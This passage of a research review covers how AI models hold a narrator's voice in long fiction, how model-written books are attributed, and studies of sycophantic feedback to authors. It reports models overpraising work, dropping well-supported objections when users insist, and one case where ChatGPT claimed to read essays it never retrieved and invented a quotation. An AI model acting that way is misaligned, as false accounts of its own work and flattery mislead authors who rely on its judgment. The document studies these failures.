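The Pageshift model was trained on examples up to 262,144 tokens long, but when it wrote at that length, it eventually fell into what Zierstek and colleagues call an "unrecoverable repetition spiral". This may be an extreme form of carry-over, in which each repeated passage gives the model another example of repetition to continue.

Other models may be less prone to this. Pageshift's model is small, and its developers deliberately trained it until its continuations were highly predictable. Wan and Chen generated novels of about 100,000 words with two general-purpose models, giving them a new prompt for each chapter that included none of the earlier prose.

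Fresh prompts make the narrator's voice harder to maintain, though, because they leave out the earlier text, which is the longest example of it. The novelist could compromise by starting each chapter in a new conversation with the style guide, factual notes, and two or three passages she has checked herself. None of these studies tested this approach.

The Pageshift model did well at the start of a book. Its first chapters left important questions open 32.2 percent of the time, while those by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so less than 8 percent of the time. This is more evidence that assistants tend to explain too much. The Pageshift model also beat GPT-5.5 on all seven of the researchers' tests of first chapters and had the top score on four. But good first chapters don't guarantee good later ones, especially since the model follows its plans less closely as the book goes on.

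### Each model's signature

If a model has a recognisable default voice, it should be possible to tell which model wrote a whole book. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 325 books, averaging 49,000 words, by ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote an outline, then wrote the book in segments, working from the outline, a running summary and the previous segment. They also gave each model extracts from human-written books as a reference.

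Their method of attribution ignores what the book is about. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, reads the text and calculates its uncertainty about each token:

e = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

P(v) is the probability that GPT-2 gives to v as the next token, and the sum covers its whole vocabulary. The value is low when one continuation is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. The method plots each value against the next to map how the prose moves between predictable and surprising words. It then compares this map with those of books by known authors to find the most similar one.

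The results below are F1 scores, which rise when a method finds more of each model's books and fall when it attributes more books to the wrong model. A perfect score is 1.

| Method and training books per model | Familiar genres | New genres |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty map, 10–35 books | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Word and character patterns, 10–35 books | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Uncertainty map, 3–5 books | 0.67 | 0.49 |
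| Word and character patterns, 3–5 books | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With enough training books, both methods usually identified the right model, even when none of the training books by that model were in the same genre. The uncertainty map also correctly classified books by ten human authors as coming from none of the models. It did much worse with books by models that weren't represented in the training books, often attributing them to one that was.

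Shetty and colleagues show that a change of subject or genre doesn't by itself remove a model's signature, so an author who specifies only the plot and genre should expect the model's usual prose. They leave attempts to disguise the style for future work, so the study doesn't establish whether an author could remove the signature by prompting for a different style. Its prompts asked each model to write a novel "in your own style" and included human extracts "just for reference", so a model that ignored the extracts' style was following the prompt.

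Some evidence suggests that the signature can survive a request for another style. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram flagged nearly all of the prompted imitations, but those were short excerpts by older models.

A signature also differs somewhat from a voice. GPT-2 may detect patterns that no reader would notice, so a narrator could sound right and still be traceable to Claude, or lose the signature and sound wrong in some new way. For an author who cares about the narrator, the first outcome is clearly better.

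### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave a model a particular voice and measured how close each chapter stayed to it. Shetty and colleagues reduce each book to a single map, which would hide any change between its beginning and end. But their method works almost as well on 10,000 tokens as on a full book, so researchers could map successive parts of a novel to see whether the later ones move toward the model's usual signature.

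A fuller experiment would also need readers and a way to separate changes in voice from changes in plot. Chapter 38 may be more emotional than chapter 2 because the story has reached its climax. To get around this, researchers could borrow the method that Ding and colleagues used on coding sessions and ask for the same scene at several points in the book:

1. Write style guides for three narrators, with sample passages. One narrator should be close to the model's default voice and one should be far from it, like the man who drives home and feeds the dogs.
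2. Have the model write several 100,000-word novels with each guide, and several more from the same outlines with no guide.
3. After chapters 1, 10, 20, 30 and 40, copy everything the model has in context and ask the copy for a short scene in which the narrator buys a car. Then discard the copy.
4. Ask readers who don't know where each scene came from to compare it with the sample passages and with the car scenes from the novels that had no guide.

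If the later scenes sound more and more like those written without a guide, the voice is reverting. If they move away from the samples but pick up habits from the preceding chapters, carry-over is the better explanation. Repeating the experiment with a description of the voice in the notes between chapters would show whether a system like NSTAgent can preserve voice as well as facts.

Readers should also compare early and late passages from published novels with a single narrator. Human authors don't keep a voice exactly the same for 100,000 words, and some change it on purpose, so a model's narrator shouldn't have to be more consistent than theirs.

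Wan and Chen paid an average of $1.32 to generate a 100,000-word story with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At that rate, fifteen novels for each of the three guides and fifteen without one would cost about $80, plus a little for the car scenes. Paying people to read the novels carefully would cost far more.

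## Tests and transcripts of flattery toward the author

Few novelists can pay readers to check every chapter, so many will ask the model whether a chapter is still in the narrator's voice or whether a new style guide is better than the old one. The answers influence what the novelist revises. If the model wrongly approves a sentimental chapter, she may leave it alone, and the sentimentality may carry over into later chapters.

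### Feedback that follows the author's opinion

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. Then they asked again with an extra sentence, such as "I really like the poem" or "I did not write the poem". Feedback on the same text became more positive when users said they liked or had written it, and more negative when they said they disliked it.

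Another of their tests is closer to voice. They chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could correctly attribute, then asked for an analysis while naming the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the mistake, and one accepted John Donne's "Song" as Sylvia Plath's. A novelist who asks whether a passage "keeps my narrator's flat, unsentimental voice" is also telling the model what answer to expect.

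Post-training probably explains part of this. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, and found that matching the user's views was one of the better predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percent. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

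Those assistants are long obsolete, but the bias isn't. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the feedback test on GPT-5.4-mini. They counted how often the extra sentence made the feedback more positive, leaving out ties, so 50 percent would mean no bias:

| Extra sentence | Default model | Told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
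| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The accuracy instruction helped a lot when the user praised the text but did little when the user disliked it. Saying "I really like" had a larger effect than claiming authorship, so a novelist who hides that she wrote a chapter should also hide her opinion of it. These figures measure only how often the feedback changed, and some of the changes may have been slight.

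### Measuring excess praise

Good work deserves praise, so counting compliments doesn't measure flattery. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define excess praise as the amount by which a response's praise exceeds what the user's contribution warrants. They calculate it in three steps:

1. A model finds the sentences that praise the user and gives each an intensity from 0 to 1. It also labels the target as the person ("You're brilliant"), the process or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). The intensities for each target add up to P.
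2. Warranted praise is W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E)). V is the quality of the contribution and E is the quality expected from that person, both from 0 to 1. σ is the S-shaped function from Rana's curve, and the other values come from fitting the formula to people's judgments.
3. Excess praise is max(0, P − W). The final score is a weighted sum of the excess for the three targets.

By this definition, "Great job!" can be fair praise for a five-year-old who solves an easy sum but excessive for an engineer who does the same.

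The test set contains 13,200 combinations of an invented user, a contribution and a way of asking. The contributions cover school maths, chemistry, economics, moral reasoning, and empty statements that sound profound, in a philosophical or a corporate style. Half the time, the user also asked, "What do you think?" These are the shares of responses with excess praise:

| Model | Contribution alone | With "What do you think?" |
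|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The reported overall rates are 12.0 percent for Claude, 29.0 percent for Qwen and 32.3 percent for DeepSeek. The 15.1 percent reported for GPT-5.4 may be a mistake, because the rates in its two conditions average about 11 percent.

The subject affected the rate of overpraise more than the choice of model did. Claude overpraised 0.3 percent of the chemistry contributions and 41.9 percent of those on moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9 percent. Claude praised the "poetic, contemplative quality" of the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance". Models most often overpraised insight, such as nuance or originality. The test included no fiction, but judging a narrator's voice is more like judging a moral argument than checking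 a chemistry answer.

Praise still carried some information. GPT-5.4's average praise score rose from 0.43 in the tenth of cases that deserved the least praise to 1.87 in the tenth that deserved the most. Warranted praise rose far more steeply, from 0.04 to 8.12. The 8.12 is uncertain, because the excess is zero whenever warranted praise is larger than actual praise, so judgments of excess can't show how much larger it should be. A novelist may still learn something from which of two chapters gets more praise, but little from the praise for a single chapter.

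Vennemeyer and colleagues tested how well their formula and a second model, GPT-5.4, could detect flattery. They compared both sets of scores with people's judgments using AUROC, the chance that a score ranks an excessive response above an acceptable one, where guessing gives 0.5. The formula scored 0.919, and GPT-5.4, asked to judge the whole conversation, scored 0.700. When the judgments came from two experienced schoolteachers who had no training in the method, the formula scored 0.843 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.699.

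People don't fully agree about excess praise either. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is again complete agreement, was 0.742 between the two researchers who labelled the responses, 0.581 between the two teachers, and 0.454 on average between teachers and researchers. The formula also needs V, the quality of the work, as an input, which is a drawback for an author trying to find out how good a chapter of a novel is.

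### Praise for essays ChatGPT hadn't read

In June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to mention in a letter to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were the strongest, ChatGPT replied that it would read them as an editor or agent would, looking for qualities such as voice and craft. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) analyses the exchange.

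Guinzburg sent ChatGPT a link to the first essay. ChatGPT had not retrieved the text, but it called the essay "a stunning piece" and praised its "unflinching emotional clarity" as "beautifully restrained". She grew suspicious when its comments on another essay left out Madonna and Instagram, and asked whether it was really reading them. ChatGPT replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted a line about Instagram that she had never written.

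When she pointed this out, ChatGPT admitted that it hadn't seen that essay but implied that it had read the ones on Medium, a publishing site. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read those either. In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, Guinzburg (2025) calls the conversation the closest thing to an episode of *Black Mirror* she hopes to experience.

This conversation shows that a model can praise a voice in terms that sound informed without having seen any of the prose. It was a single exchange with a 2025 product, so it can't show how common such failures are. The novelist with the unsentimental narrator would most like to hear "beautifully restrained", but the phrase would fit thousands of essays. She can guard against this by pasting in the text instead of a link, asking for quotations, and checking that they appear in the chapter.

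Vauhini Vara, a novelist and technology journalist, asked ChatGPT for feedback on chapters of *Searches* (2025), her book about big technology companies, and printed the conversations in the book. She explains in a Guardian essay, *ChatGPT may be polite, but it’s not cooperating with you*, that she wanted to see what the exercise would reveal about the politics of her own language and ChatGPT's. Some headlines presented the book as a story told with the chatbot's help, but she writes that her goal was "critique, not collaboration". She had repeatedly warned against using such models for self-expression.

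Vara was therefore studying ChatGPT's feedback rather than taking its advice. An author who does want advice could read the feedback with some of the same detachment, since a comment may reveal more about ChatGPT than about her chapter.

### When the author argues back

Feedback often turns into a discussion. For example, the model objects to a paragraph, the novelist defends it, and the model withdraws the objection. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations of five messages from a simulated user and five replies. In 390 scenarios, the user pressed for a judgment or action that might not be justified. Another 110 tested whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances without distorting them.

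With a basic prompt, the models failed between 26.2 percent (Grok 4.6) and 64.4 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that a DeepSeek model failed. The most common fault was giving up a well-supported position just because the user insisted, which happened in 33 percent of the scenarios on average.

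Of the failures the judge model cited, 94 percent came after the first reply. This is weaker evidence that sycophancy builds up than it may seem, because four of the five replies come after the first, so the figure would be 80 percent if every reply were equally risky. The scenarios also let the pressure accumulate. Still, if the novelist objects without giving a reason and the model then agrees with her, she learns very little from its agreement.

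FIGS distinguishes warmth from giving in. A model can acknowledge how hard it was to write about a brother's death and still point out that the narrator explains himself in the last paragraph. It gives in if its sympathy changes its verdict. The judge checked this by imagining the reply without the sentence that most favoured the user. The fault was mild if the recommendation would stay the same, and serious if the reader would reach a different conclusion.

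An author can test feedback on a chapter for flattery by crossing out the compliments and reading what remains. She should also check where the main objection appears. Under the FIGS rules, a reply is sycophantic if it opens with "the draft looks good" and buries a serious problem among minor edits.

### Does asking for harsh criticism help?

Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent and Gemini's from 64.4 to 7.4 percent. But the models became colder. In the scenarios about feelings and circumstances, failures rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5 to 41.8 percent for Gemini.

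Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. It cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models they tried without making them colder, although they had tuned it on their own scoring rules. Some of the new failures involved misrepresenting what the user had said. This may be a bigger problem for a novelist than coldness, because editorial feedback isn't much use if it misstates her aims for the narrator.

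Asking a model to be brutal rather than accurate may only replace unearned praise with unearned blame. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on disputes between people and found that telling it not to be sycophantic turned its bias against the user. Showing the model the answer of a copy that had never seen the biasing information worked much better. The novelist can get a similar effect by submitting unlabelled passages in new conversations. This precaution would also have made Heath's comparison of his two books fairer.

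Even unbiased criticism is only useful if it finds the right faults. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, tested this with about 1,300 very short stories, three-quarters of which they had damaged. They deleted a sentence, swapped two sentences, or translated the story into German and back ten times. Eight models gave feedback, and people rated a sample of it from 0 to 1:

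| Prompt | Would following it improve the story? | Would it fix the biggest problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the one problem, in one sentence | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Give one sentence of feedback | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Give a bulleted list | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Give a bulleted list, using these categories | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The prompt that demanded a fault did worst. The length of the answer can't explain this, because the second prompt also asked for one sentence. Suggestions for undamaged stories were less useful than those for damaged ones, so pressing a model for faults in a good page may lead to changes that make the page worse.

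Praise was unreliable too. Every prompt told the models to call a story "perfect as-is" if they found no problem, but even for the most precise model, only about half the stories it called perfect were undamaged. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a missing sentence in a story is a much simpler problem than an unintended change of voice in a novel.

*Beyond Human-Likeness* compares a model's criticism with that of expert reviewers, though on scientific papers. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) reports what happened when researchers prompted Gemma, a Google model, to review like an expert:

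| Measure | Human reviewers | Default Gemma | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of argument | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Criticism of high-level issues | 0.446 | 0.377 | 0.406 |
| Guidance for improvement | 0.437 | 0.364 | 0.307 |

The expert prompt made the criticism much more elaborate but only slightly more focused on high-level issues, and it reduced the guidance on what to do next. Similarly, an author who asks the model to act as a famously strict editor may get longer complaints about the same things. Neither experiment compared "be brutal" feedback on a novel with the opinions of professional editors, so the accuracy of that feedback is unknown.

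*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that methods for making a model resist unsupported pressure often also make it less willing to change its answer when the user offers real evidence. No refusals to change an answer in the face of evidence appeared in the FIGS tests, even with the accuracy prompt, so the problem may depend on the method. It would matter to a novelist who has her narrator break down in chapter 30 on purpose, since a good editor should reconsider an objection once she explains the choice.

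### Praise that an author can check

Specific comments may be more useful than harsh ones. For *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten university writing tutors and then built Writor, a tool that comments on drafts without writing text for the user to copy. To avoid sycophancy, it ties praise to particular features of the draft and pairs it with criticism. Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers reviewed the tool and thought its approach to feedback was at least as good as that of commercial chatbots, but they gave it their lowest ratings for specificity.

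Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, also note that models' feedback on fiction is often generic and misses the most critical problem. They trained a model to give better feedback and found that actionable suggestions contributed most to making feedback constructive.

A novelist can't check praise such as "The restraint is haunting." Praise such as "The line about the dogs works because he doesn't say why he fed them" can be wrong, so it is more informative if it is right. But specific detail doesn't guarantee that praise is accurate, since ChatGPT also gave Guinzburg specific quotations.

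The novelist can test the model she uses as an editor by planting a fault, much as Rashkin and colleagues did. She could add "because it was easier than admitting how much I missed him" to a clean chapter and ask the model to quote every sentence in which the narrator explains a feeling. If it misses the planted one, she has little reason to trust its assessment that chapter 12 is fine.

### Is it sycophancy if nobody feels flattered?

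Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that researchers often claim to have found sycophancy without asking people how they perceive the replies. In the papers they reviewed, researchers typically stated an opinion, added a persona or asked "Are you sure?", then measured how the model's answer changed. Some had another model judge the answers. Batzner and colleagues would call such results "agreeableness bias" unless the study also measures human perception.

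This was a fair criticism of the papers they reviewed, which date from 2022 to 2024, but it applies less to the work from 2026. Vennemeyer and colleagues checked their measure against people's judgments, and Naveed and Fain had people use GPT-5.4-mini with one of four prompts.

In one of Naveed and Fain's studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with the model. They gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default one. Users may therefore not be able to pick a reliable editor by how satisfied they feel. However, the prompts changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, and either could have affected the ratings.

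In the other study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after getting feedback. The sycophantic versions did no measurable harm, and a model graded the final emails about equally good whichever version people used. But an email about receiving the wrong headphones is easy to write, and most people know what they want it to achieve. An author who can't tell whether her narrator has changed depends more on the feedback.

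The objection only partly applies to steering a voice, because the novelist needs to know whether the model's verdict depends on the chapter or on what she has said about it. She can test this directly by submitting the same chapter with a different sentence about it, whether or not she feels flattered.

### Why a model can praise a style guide and ignore it

Claude endorsed Craft's style guide and then broke it in the next scene. This seems odd for a model that tends to please, since following the guide would have pleased Craft more.

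A model can agree to an author's style request and then fail to follow it, because agreeing and complying are separate tasks. To agree, the model only has to write a sentence or two that the author's message makes obvious, whereas complying requires suitable choices throughout a chapter, often against the habits of its default voice. Agreeing adds a friendly sentence to the context window, but it doesn't change the model's weights or give it any new ability to write in the style.

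In tests, a model can also be more sycophantic in one way but not in another. When users repeatedly challenged the answers of Naveed and Fain's most sycophantic version, only 8.7 percent ended up correct, compared with 59.6 percent for the default version. Yet the words "I really like" biased its feedback no more than they biased the default version's. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly distinguish praise from agreement, because a model can call an argument brilliant and still reject its conclusion.

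Post-training favours prose that raters liked, so the model's default voice may itself be a product of pleasing people other than the author. General readers in the imitation experiments tended to reward writing that was easy to follow, and raters like them might have favoured a narrator who kindly explains his grief. If so, the model adapts its replies to the novelist's taste but still writes prose that suits the raters.

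None of these studies asked a model to endorse a style rule and then counted how often it broke the rule, but an author could do this in an afternoon. She could write ten rules and their opposites, such as "never name an emotion" and "always name the emotion", and ask about each in a new conversation as if she had just thought of it. Then she could have the model draft the same scenes under each rule and count how often it breaks the rule. If the model praises both versions of a rule, its approval can't help her choose between them. If it breaks the rules it praised as often as the ones it criticised, its approval also doesn't predict how well it will follow a rule.
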